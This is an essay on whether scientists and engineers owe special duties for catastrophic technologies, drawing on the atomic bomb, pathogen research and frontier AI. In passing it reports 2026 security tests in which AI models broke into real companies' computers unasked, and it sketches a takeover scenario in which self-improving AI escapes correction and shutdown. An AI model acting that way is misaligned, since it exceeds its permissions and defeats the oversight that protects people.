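# The special moral responsibility of scientists and technologists for catastrophic technologies

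## What is asked of those who build dangerous technologies

The moral responsibility of scientists and engineers for catastrophic technologies is a question in applied ethics, and most of the writing on it dates from after the atomic bomb. A catastrophic technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Some engineered pathogens may also qualify, and many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think future AI systems may too. The builders are the scientists and engineers whose skilled work helps create the dangerous capability, and the executives who direct them. People disagree about whether builders owe more than everyone else, what they owe, and how much they would be to blame if the technology went wrong.

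Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI systems. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger, who remained at the company, wrote on X that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for the hardest part of the problem. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, publicly agreed the same week. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

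What should a person in Hubinger's position do on the next working day? If the worst happened, or something close to it, how much of the blame would be his? Both questions are harder because he works on making the systems safer, but that work also goes into the product. Anthropic's page *Alignment* describes a team that develops methods and data for training Claude, the AI model the company sells.

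### Frontier AI and the talk of extinction

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that train them. A single system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions in biology, because its makers train it on an enormous body of data instead of programming it task by task. Companies now run many of these systems as agents, which can browse the internet, write and execute code and pursue a task with little supervision. *Why are companies unable to do anything*, in Eastern Eye, points out that this gives a system many more chances to behave in ways its creators did not expect. Alignment is the work of getting such a system to do what people intend. Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, but he worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", as the Hindustan Times quotes him in *'We really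 believe AI could kill all humans'*. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the ablest humans at thinking and solving problems. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. The fear is roughly that AI systems take over more and more of AI research, progress outruns people's ability to check the results, and the process yields a system much more capable than its makers that is pursuing something they did not intend. They could then neither correct it nor switch it off, and whether humans survived would depend on what the system was pursuing. Marks says that researchers have no reliable way to rule this out, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

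People disagree about how seriously to take this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a system need not beat people at everything to be dangerous, only at enough things, as Outlook India reports in *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. Some evidence also comes from security tests in 2026, when models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got into the computers of real companies although nobody had asked them to. According to Eastern Eye, Anthropic said that it had run its models without their usual safeguards and that misconfigured test environments contributed. These incidents show systems going beyond their instructions, which is still far from a system that improves itself and resists correction. Critics add that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them, and VandeHei and Allen, who take the warnings seriously, concede that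 they are "impossible to validate or appraise". The charge of hype is hard to reconcile with an employee's statement that his firm has no plan for its central problem. It is also hard to reconcile with a revised version of Anthropic's share-sale filing, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI #193*, in which the company warns investors that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence that this will happen, but a company is also unlikely to use a list of risks to advertise.

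### Several meanings of "responsible"

"The scientists were responsible for the bomb" can mean at least three things, and the legal philosopher John Gardner complains that many authors use whichever sense of "responsible" suits their argument at the moment.

Causal responsibility, the thinnest sense of responsibility, means having helped to bring about an outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breakdown, though nobody blames it. People can be responsible in this way too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but may deserve no blame for it.

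In the 1930s the physicist Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome bombarded elements with neutrons. Other laboratories took the experiments further, and at the end of 1938 this work led to the discovery that a uranium nucleus can split. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, holds that no one at the time of Fermi's experiments could have foreseen where they would lead. That is a little too strong, since by Nagamiya's own account the physicist Leó Szilárd had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and filed a patent on it the next year. But Szilárd did not know which element would sustain one, and it is hard to fault Fermi for not knowing either.

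Culpability, the degree to which a person deserves blame, depends on how much control the person had and how much they knew or should have known. A captain who runs a ship aground while drunk is more culpable than one who followed a faulty chart. Much of the philosophical literature on culpability debates free will, but those debates matter little for people who build dangerous technologies. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, remarks that nobody thinks scientific training impairs moral reasoning, and that scientists do not usually work under threat of force.

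The same article distinguishes two sources of duty. General responsibility is what every moral agent owes, including not imposing unreasonable risks on others. Motorists, for example, owe care to pedestrians whatever their job. Role responsibility comes with a position, such as a parent's duty to look after a particular child. Roles usually add to a person's general duties, but occasionally they remove one. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a past crime that a client confesses, where another person would have to report it. Douglas thinks this works only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. Scientists have role responsibilities that serve the production of knowledge and that hardly anyone disputes, among them reporting data honestly, answering valid criticism, reviewing colleagues' work and training students. It is much less settled whether a scientist's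 role also changes what he or she owes to people outside science.

A special responsibility is a duty that falls more heavily on builders than on other people, whatever the reason for it. Similarly, when a passenger collapses on a plane, most people would say that a doctor on board must get up to help and that the other passengers may stay in their seats. They would say so before deciding whether the duty comes from the doctor's profession, from the doctor's skill, or from being the only one who can help.

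Two further terms, recklessness and negligence, describe fault for harm that a person never intended. Douglas takes them from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote in 1970 that a person is reckless "when one knowingly creates an unreasonable risk to self or others", and negligent when one "unknowingly but faultily creates such a risk". Suppose a landowner burns off a dry field in summer and the fire spreads to the neighbours. Seeing the danger and going ahead without caring would be reckless, while never thinking about how to control the fire would be negligent. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* gives another example of negligence, a doctor who prescribes a drug without finding out whether the patient is allergic to it. Feinberg's definition of negligence also covers people who weigh a risk but get it wrong through haste, wilful blindness or bad judgment.

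Both definitions depend on what counts as an "unreasonable" risk. Speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital may be justified, while speeding for fun is not, even if the danger to pedestrians is the same. Negligence also raises the question of how much foresight to demand, which courts and philosophers usually settle by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. Douglas expects this test to be easier to apply to scientists than to the public, because scientists work in close communities and constantly discuss what their results might imply, so outsiders can find out what a particular scientist should have known.

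These definitions don't settle whether Hubinger is reckless. He has announced the danger, so he can't claim that he failed to notice it. He is reckless if the risk is unreasonable and his work adds to it, but not if the risk is reasonable or his work reduces it. People who agree about every fact of his career can disagree about both conditions. An engineer who works near him and has never thought about the danger may be negligent.

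The two questions about Hubinger also concern different times. Philosophers distinguish prospective responsibility, the duties a person has now, from retrospective responsibility, which is liability to praise or blame for what the person has done. A person can have one without much of the other. Someone who joins a weapons laboratory tomorrow has duties from the first day but bears no blame for its past, while someone who retired from it years ago may deserve blame and have little left to do about it. The relevant evidence also differs. Whether the physicists of 1943 acted wrongly depends on what they could have known then, so what happened in 1945 matters only as far as they could have foreseen it. A builder deciding what to do now can use everything known today. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have written mostly about blame, but a builder who still has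 choices to make has more need of work on prospective responsibility.

### The cases in order

- 1939–1945, the atomic bomb. Szilárd drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs; the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
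- 1955, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others called on governments to face the possibility that nuclear war would end the human race.
- 1957, Pugwash. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, the first of a long series of conferences on nuclear arms.
- 1974–1975, recombinant DNA. Molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for resuming them.
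- From 2001, pathogen research. Australian researchers published the finding that a mousepox virus with one added gene could kill vaccinated mice, and a dispute began over whether anyone should do or print such work. It flared up again in 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.
- 2023–2026, frontier AI. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that named extinction as a risk of AI, and in July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of such companies called for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately.

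### Where the cases differ

Writers often compare these episodes, especially nuclear weapons and AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. Critics of the comparison argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that people disagree far more about its risks than about those of a nuclear weapon, and that non-state actors do much of the development. Three differences matter most for the responsibility of individual builders.

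One difference is who ordered the work. Scientists pressed the idea of a bomb on the American government, which then took over the project. A federal committee provided $6,000 for the first uranium and graphite in October 1939, and from September 1942 a general, Leslie Groves, was in charge. The biologists of 1974 largely chose their own experiments. Private firms direct frontier AI, and they have investors to satisfy. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A physicist with doubts in 1945 could appeal to the government that had commissioned the weapon, whereas an AI researcher appeals first to managers, and a government that wanted to stop the work would have to do so from outside the firm.

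The cases also differ in whether someone must decide to use the technology before it does harm. An atomic bomb is used only when somebody orders it, so its designers can point to a later choice by someone else. Before the first test, though, physicists had to satisfy themselves that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, a disaster that would have needed no order beyond the one to carry out the test. Pathogen research carries both dangers, since a virus can leak from a laboratory without anyone deciding to release it, and an attacker can copy a published method. Frontier AI does too, since a criminal might use a model to attack a hospital's computers, and a model might do damage that nobody requested, as the security tests of 2026 showed on a small scale.

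A catastrophe might also leave nobody to repair the damage. The usual responses to wrongdoing depend on survivors: the guilty feel remorse, make amends or are punished, and others learn from the failure and write better rules. Survivors of Hiroshima have campaigned against nuclear weapons ever since, and some physicists spent decades working on arms control. After human extinction, nobody would remain to blame or compensate anyone, so the builders would have to meet any moral obligations beforehand. A lesser catastrophe, such as a pandemic started by a laboratory accident or a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions, would probably leave courts, historians and perhaps some of the builders, but no way to compensate for the full loss.

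## Deciding whether creators owe more than other people

Writers have disagreed about whether scientists owe the public less than other people do, the same, or more. The claim that they owe less had eminent defenders after Hiroshima, and Douglas describes it as the standard view for the next half-century.

### The case for exempting scientists

In his 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman resisted a growing demand that scientists answer for the uses of their work. He argued, in a passage that Douglas quotes, that understanding nature takes everything people have, so in attempting it "man can dare to accept no handicaps". On this view, society gains so much from knowledge that it should excuse scientists from other duties, including the duty to think about what happens to their results outside science. Bridgman also objected on practical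 grounds that a physicist who had to make sure that only good came of a discovery would spend his life forecasting its uses and lobbying for laws to control them, and would do both badly.

Bridgman's own conduct was less consistent. In 1939 he had announced that he would no longer discuss his experiments with citizens of totalitarian states. *Intolerance*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that scientists all over the country were endorsing his stand, while *The Press*, in the same newspaper, carried a protest that science and truth could never belong to one nation. Someone who closes his laboratory to visitors for political reasons can't think that the outside world is none of a scientist's business. Perhaps Bridgman thought only that nobody else should impose such limits on him. But a person can believe that and still think scientists have a duty to limit themselves.

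J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning, he spoke to the scientists there about why they had done it. In the speech, which the laboratory put online in 2023 as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos*, he listed the reasons people gave: fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, a belief that the world should know what was possible, and confidence that the United States was the least dangerous place to develop it. He thought these were all true, but said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity". He told them that "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing", because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it.

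This is a weak defence, and some of the evidence against it comes from the same speech. Oppenheimer told his audience that the bomb had involved no revolutionary ideas and that none of them had learned very much from it in a deep sense. If so, the value of knowledge can hardly justify the work. The power went to one government rather than to mankind, and he complained that the president kept claiming "unilateral responsibility" for it. A strong wish to finish a piece of work is also not a compulsion that excuses anybody. Oppenheimer did not ask for an exemption. He said the problem involved scientists perhaps more than any other group in the world, and he closed by reminding his audience that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too".

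The most durable defence appeals to a division of labour, in which scientists discover, engineers build and politicians decide on use. As late as 1994 the physicist Rudolf Mößbauer, another Nobel laureate, said that people in basic research have no responsibility at all, although he thought applied physics was different. In *The social conscience of scientists*, the medical physicist and peace campaigner Joseph Rotblat (1999) grants that this defence was perhaps tenable when decades passed between a discovery and its use, and different people worked on each. Now, he writes, a discovery can be applied immediately, and the same people may do both kinds of work.

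Jacob Bronowski (1956), in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, gave a democratic argument for leaving such decisions to the nation. He thought that people who tell scientists "you should not have invented this" are asking them to make a decision that is not theirs. His example of a scientist who made such a decision himself was Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos physicist who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. This is a good argument against a scientist who decides on his own authority which countries will have a weapon, but it is much less convincing against a scientist who declines to design one, since he withholds only his own labour and the nation can still hire somebody else.

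### Douglas's reply

Douglas compares scientists to defence lawyers, whose exemption from reporting a client's crime depends on other people having the job of uncovering it. To claim a similar exemption, scientists would have to show that someone else has the job of foreseeing what their research might do, but no institution does.

She then attacks Bridgman's premise that knowledge outranks everything else. If it did, parents would willingly offer their children for biochemical testing, since controlled experiments on people would be the best and perhaps the only way to learn a chemical's full effects on the body. Nobody accepts that conclusion. Knowledge is a great good, but scientists have to weigh it against other goods, as people in other occupations do with the goods they pursue.

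Douglas argues that an outside body responsible for foreseeing every consequence of research would have to intervene far more than ethics boards do. Those boards review experiments on human subjects, usually at one stage of a project, and scientists gave up some autonomy when they accepted them. But many important choices come up in the middle of research, when someone adjusts a method, classifies an ambiguous result or interprets the data, and readers of the published paper may not be able to tell that there was a choice. The overseers would have to follow the project at every stage, with authority to change it. Regulating only the applications would not be enough, because a finding can change how people see themselves and what they can do before anyone has built anything, and no outsider can then withdraw it. The overseers would also often know less than the scientists; physicists inside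 the Manhattan Project, for example, were the ones who thought of the danger to the atmosphere and then ruled it out.

She also considers a compromise in which scientists would think about consequences only while choosing their methods. She rejects it because research rarely goes to plan, and it would be strange to ignore unexpected events after thinking hard about the expected ones. Scientists must therefore either carry the duty themselves or give it to others, along with most of their freedom to direct their own work.

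That last step is too strong. A regulator could take on much of the scientists' burden without overseeing every decision. It could rule on the few choices that might plausibly kill large numbers of people, such as whether to make a virus more transmissible, and leave the choice of statistical test to the researcher. Douglas accepts that the burden can be partly shared, so the scientists' portion could shrink as such bodies improved. The threat of losing autonomy also matters little to an engineer at an AI company, who works under managers and doesn't have much to begin with. But the comparison with the lawyer applies fully to this engineer. The engineer can't assume that someone else is responsible for foreseeing the harm unless somebody in the company or the government really has that job, with enough knowledge and authority to do it.

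In Douglas's account, scientists have the same duty as everyone else to take due care. Compared with a motorist, though, a scientist can do far more harm and nearly always faces unfamiliar situations, so taking care requires more thought and may slow the research down. She argues that the power of science makes the duty more urgent but is not its source. The duty still counts as a special responsibility because it demands more of builders.

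A duty to avoid imposing unreasonable risks can require only so much, however. Suppose a physicist worked carefully at Los Alamos, on a project he reasonably thought justified, and went back to teaching in 1946. He no longer imposes a risk on anyone. If that is his only duty, he owes the world no more about nuclear weapons than anyone else does. Many of the physicists felt they owed more, but it takes a further argument to show that they were right.

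### Five grounds for a heavier duty

The Association of Los Alamos Scientists, founded on 30 August 1945, less than four weeks after Hiroshima, held that its members' special knowledge gave them, in certain spheres, "special political and social responsibilities beyond their obligations as individual citizens". The mathematician Michael Atiyah made a similar argument in his 1997 Schrödinger lecture, which Rotblat summarises. Atiyah said that scientists understand the technical problems better than the average politician or citizen, so they can help to solve them and warn of dangers to come. The same reasoning applies in ordinary life, where someone who knows that a bridge is down should stop the traffic.

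The obvious reply is that someone can know how a bomb works without knowing what a country should do about it. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Scientists in Public Affairs* recorded the complaint that scientists were "pulling rank" when they spoke on the social implications of their work. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, agreed up to a point. He wrote that studying physics "does not make philosopher-kings", and that a question such as how to secure peace lacks what makes science reliable, above all experiments that expose mistakes. I think this gives scientists reason to be modest about policy but leaves their duty to inform largely intact.

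Someone who knows that a bridge is down can warn others without a theory of transport. A more serious limitation of basing creators' duty on their knowledge is that people who didn't build the technology can have the same knowledge. A physicist who understood the atomic bomb but had refused to join the Manhattan Project would have had the same duty to explain it.

Builders differ from other people in having started the chain of events. "If you create something, you should be concerned with the consequences", Atiyah said, and he compared making a discovery with having a child. But almost everyone whose work contributed to an invention helped to cause it. Manhattan Project scientists used Einstein's formula E = mc² to estimate the power of the bomb. The philosopher John Forge points out in *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (2008) that Einstein had thought the formula a peculiarity and did not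 expect anyone even to confirm it. It would be absurd to blame him for Hiroshima because of the formula. The comparison with children also has a problem, since parents become less responsible for a child as it grows up and makes its own choices.

In *The Responsible Scientist*, Forge addresses the problem by appealing to foresight. He argues that scientists are responsible not only for what they intended but also for what they foresaw and some of what they should have foreseen. On this view, Einstein is not responsible for what his 1905 work later made possible. But doing "pure" research does not in itself excuse a scientist, since Forge holds that pure and applied research differ in their aims and institutional setting, not their content. Fermi's 1942 experiment, which achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, confirmed some nuclear theory, opened the way to nuclear power and was the first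 step towards manufacturing plutonium. At another time he would have published the result in a journal. What he could foresee from it in 1942 depended on the project he was part of, and he knew that project's purpose.

Harm is easy to foresee in weapons research, because a weapon's designer sets out to provide a means of doing it, whatever else he hopes to achieve. In a later book, *Designed to Kill* (2012), Forge argues that weapons research is wrong, partly because a design outlasts the war that prompted it, so the designer cannot know who will eventually use it or for what. A defender of wartime research would answer that refusing to do it also has foreseeable victims, if the aggressor arms and the other side does not.

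Foresight matters a great deal for blame, but less for what a person should do afterwards. A driver whose lorry spills oil on a road has to warn other drivers and help clean up the oil, even if nobody could have predicted the leak, and a passer-by owes less. This explains how the physicist who went back to teaching could owe more than the dentist without having done anything wrong. The principle applies to everybody who creates a hazard, so Douglas could accept it without giving scientists a separate moral code.

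The philosopher Hans Jonas based responsibility on power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that older ethics dealt mainly with people close by in space and time, whereas modern technology can affect the conditions of life for everyone who comes later, so duties have to grow too. His model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn. The baby can give nothing in return, but it has a claim on the parent because it is helpless and its survival depends on the parent. Jonas saw future generations as being in a similar position, and he concluded that people must act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

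But most builders have little of this power. An engineer on a large project controls one component. Scientists can change the course of a technology most easily at the beginning, when few people work on it, but that is also when the dangers are hardest to see. By the summer of 1945, the people who had designed the bomb could not decide where it would be dropped. Power is therefore a good reason to expect a lot from a laboratory director or a chief executive, less from a senior researcher who would be hard to replace, and little from a technician. It applies equally to presidents, even though they don't build the technology.

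Scientists may also owe more because of what they receive from the public. *On Genies and Bottles* (Koepsell, 2009) argues that they work largely on public money and with unusual freedom, and that as beneficiaries of public trust and wealth they must consider the consequences of their inquiries. But if taxpayers pay for research and get it, the exchange is fair and scientists owe nothing further. Taxpayers might also expect useful applications for their money, which could be a reason to build more. AI companies depend mainly on private investors, but their employees may owe more for a different reason. Employees who own shares gain when the company moves fast, while people without shares bear part of the risk. It is unfair to keep the winnings from a gamble and leave others with the losses, so these employees should be more willing than most to accept the downsides of caution, such as a later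 launch. This argument applies even more strongly to large investors, and it doesn't establish who should be responsible for foreseeing harm.

Finally, builders chose their work. Someone who joins a company whose own head has named extinction as a risk can't complain of having to think about it. Physicists in 1943 had the excuse of a world war, which AI researchers lack. The best objection is that people who take a job agree only to its terms. A chemist who took a university post agreed to teach and to report data honestly, not to protect the human race. Some roles do carry duties that their holders can't trim; a new father, for example, can't accept only the pleasant ones. People agree about what fathers owe, however, and don't yet agree about scientists. Having chosen the work doesn't settle what the duty is, but it does answer the complaint that a duty established on other grounds is an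 unfair burden.

### Research with everyone as its subject

Koepsell thinks research that could threaten the whole species is more like a drug trial than like driving. A motorist may impose a small risk on pedestrians without asking them, but a doctor running a trial must ask the patients first. After the crimes of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code set rules for experiments on people, and the American Belmont Report later set out three principles: respect for persons, which includes asking for consent; beneficence; and justice, which includes protecting the vulnerable. Review boards apply these principles to the people enrolled in a study. Koepsell wants scientists to apply them to humanity at large, because "we are all human subjects of certain inquiries".

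Koepsell's main example is smallpox. By 1977 a worldwide campaign had eradicated the disease in nature, and because the virus has no host except humans, destroying the laboratory stocks could have eliminated it entirely. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their stocks, and some scientists argued for keeping them, both then and when destruction was proposed again in 1999. American researchers later exposed monkeys to massive doses of the virus. Nearly all of them died without human-like symptoms, but a couple developed something similar to the human disease, and this possible animal model became a new argument for keeping the stocks. Koepsell finds the reasoning circular, since the world would not need the defensive research if scientists had supported destruction in the first place. He compares the virus with ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes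 all the water it touches and wipes out nearly all life. Ice-nine does not exist in nature, so research on it would protect nobody unless someone had already made it.

The charge of circularity is fair against the people who argued for keeping the virus, but less decisive against a researcher in 2000, when Soviet stocks might already have leaked. Koepsell admits that knowing of a specific hostile programme would change the answer. His rough rule for such cases is that research on a deadly thing is permissible only if L + P > R, where L is the likelihood that others will independently discover and use it, P is the potential benefit of investigating now, and R is the risk. He scores ice-nine at 99 + 0 against 100 and smallpox research at 70 + 10 against 90, so both fail. But under this rule, a benefit of 2 points would justify making ice-nine. The rule adds a probability to a benefit, though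 they are different kinds of quantity, and it counts the likelihood of misuse by others in favour of the research, whether or not going first would prevent any of it.

His comparison with medical trials is better than his arithmetic, but no scientist can get the consent of eight billion people. If one refusal were enough to stop a project, no risky research would ever start. Builders could realistically seek, at most, permission from public authorities that answer to the people at risk. Even that requirement would be stricter than a motorist's, because builders could not rely only on their own judgment that the risk was reasonable.

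### When other people make the final choice

Koepsell adapts a slogan of the American gun lobby in order to criticise it: "Science doesn't kill people; people with technologies kill people". The slogan rests on a reasonable idea, that when a free and informed adult decides to use something for harm, the responsibility falls mainly on him rather than on the people who supplied the means. Lawyers call such a decision a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. Most people would hold a murderer responsible for a stabbing, not the maker of the kitchen knife.

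Koepsell replies that even societies fond of liberty do not leave everything to the final user, since they do not let gun enthusiasts own tactical nuclear bombs. That shows that governments may restrict dangerous things, but not that the inventors of those things are to blame. A better reply is that a later choice by someone else does not excuse a person who foresaw it or should have guarded against it. A decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked is partly to blame when a thief walks in, even though the thief chose freely. Blame need not be a fixed quantity that people divide between them, so the decorator's share does not make the thief less guilty. An order to drop the atomic bomb was a foreseeable use of it. The objection has more force for the scientists who discovered fission in 1938, because their finding had many possible uses and they had no weapon in mind.

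The argument that responsibility shifts to whoever misuses a technology is weakest where the technology can do harm without a user. If a virus escapes from a laboratory through a faulty filter, nobody has misused it. The same holds if an AI system does serious damage that nobody requested. Somebody will have decided to release the system, and a customer may have given it access to a bank account or a power station, but these people will usually have relied on what the builders told them about its safety. Unlike a thief, a person who acts on such an assurance leaves some of the responsibility with whoever gave it.

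An AI system could itself be the new agent whose free choice breaks the chain from creator to harm only if it can deserve blame, which is at best doubtful for present systems. Even if it could, its builders would have trained it, tested it and chosen to run it, so they are more like the keeper of a tiger than the parent of a grown-up son. Common-law courts have traditionally made the keeper pay for harm the tiger does, even if the keeper took every precaution. Owing compensation is different from deserving blame, but nobody thinks the tiger's decision to bite excuses the keeper. A builder might therefore be less responsible for a fraud that a criminal commits with a model than for damage that the model does unprompted.

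### The scientific community as the bearer of the duty

The duty discussed so far belongs to individuals, who can meet it most simply by keeping out of dangerous work. The Canadian organisation Science for Peace denies that this is enough. It argues that Zyklon-B, the poison used in the Nazi gas chambers, depended on knowledge built up by an intellectual community, and that the biologist's responsibility "is not merely to get somebody else's name" attached to such a job. Atiyah said that scientists form an international fraternity and are well placed to take a global view, which is a reason to think they could do more together.

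*The collective responsibilities of science* (Politi, 2024) argues that the responsibilities of science fall mainly on groups of scientists rather than individuals. One person can't do excellent research while also anticipating its effects and talking to the public, but a group can divide the work. A group can also do things that no member could do alone. The philosopher Janet Kourany, whom Politi cites, compares the scientific community to a trade union. A single worker has little influence over conditions, but a scientific community that refused to pursue a certain kind of research could effectively control whether it happened.

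Sceptics object that groups have no minds and so cannot intend anything. The usual answer is that a group can bear responsibility if it has a procedure for reaching decisions that are more than the sum of its members' preferences. Companies and well-run laboratories have such procedures. The world's physicists had none in 1939, so it is hard to see what it would mean for them, as a group, to have failed in a duty. The philosopher Frank Hindriks's account fits unorganised groups better. Politi illustrates it with a rescue in which twelve children are drifting out to sea and three parents are on the beach. Each parent could save one child by swimming, but two adults could save all twelve with a nearby boat. Each parent first has an individual duty to get the others to join in, and once they have joined forces, they have a collective duty to launch the boat.

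This works less well with thousands of people, each of whom may think that joining will make no difference. Hindriks replies that the duty holds when success is likely enough. Politi concludes from this that, in a large scientific community, the duty falls first on established scientists with knowledge and influence, and that a junior researcher with neither may be excused.

Once a group is organised, it can give the duty to particular people. The philosopher Kristina Rolin points out that if everyone on a beach dives in after a drowning swimmer, more people may drown, so it is better to have a lifeguard. Politi worries that everyone else will then stop paying attention. He takes a remedy from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, who holds that the other members still have a duty to check that the chosen person is doing the job, and to act if not.

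Politi developed this account for the positive task of directing research towards what society needs. He thinks existing codes and committees already cover much of the prevention of harm, which is optimistic for catastrophic technologies. In 2021 Douglas still insisted that freedom and responsibility "must rest with the individual scientist". The two views are closer in practice than they sound, because a group can act only if some of its members do. An engineer who builds the product at an AI company with a safety team could leave the safety work to that team, but he would have to find out whether the team is doing it and whether anyone has to listen to its findings. If either answer is no, the duty returns to him and his colleagues.

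## Estimating whether the work could end humanity

Builders who owe the public a duty of care have to find out how dangerous their work is. Engineers usually learn this partly by trial and error. When a bridge sways or a prototype car crumples, they improve the next design. Nobody could learn that way from a disaster that killed everyone, so the builders of a technology that might cause one have to estimate the danger beforehand, from theory and smaller experiments. The physicists of the Manhattan Project seem to have been the first to face this problem seriously.

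### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion makes light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller wondered whether nitrogen nuclei might fuse too, heating the air around them until the reaction spread across the planet. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023).

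Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain when nuclear fusion could spread through the air. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. Each fusion releases energy that heats the surroundings, but hot electrons also give off X-rays, which pass through the air and carry energy away. The reaction can spread only if each new layer of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation; otherwise it dies out.

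In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report. Where they lacked data they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as their size allowed. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. At its lowest it was about 1.6, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints. That margin is thin, but it applied at tens of billions of degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million.

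The report came a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test, which took place in July 1945. At the time of the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists relied on theory. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the analysis, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

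The most famous estimate, three in a million, probably didn't come from any calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. He reportedly told her that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, infers that Compton did give the figure, because he never corrected the article, but can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. Kent consulted Bethe through a colleague,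 and Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. Bethe considered ignition impossible, so he thought probabilities didn't apply.

That certainty was easier to justify later than in 1945. The report acknowledged that the air might burn in a more complicated way than its model covered, and it called for further work. Still, the physicists did much of what they should have. They raised the question three years before the test, gave it to people who could answer it, and kept checking afterwards. Secrecy weakened their review, because everyone who checked the argument belonged to the project. Bethe said that Compton, who was still worried years later, had never seen the calculations.

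### When the safety argument is wrong

Los Alamos did make a serious error less than nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the underlying theory but had not modelled a reaction of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. That reaction supplied most of the energy. The designers were able and knew that the stakes were high. An error of this size could not have ignited the atmosphere, because the safety margin against ignition was much wider, but it would matter wherever safety depended on a precise prediction.

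Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson. When a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants to know the chance all things considered, including the possibility that the report contains a mistake:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

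The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

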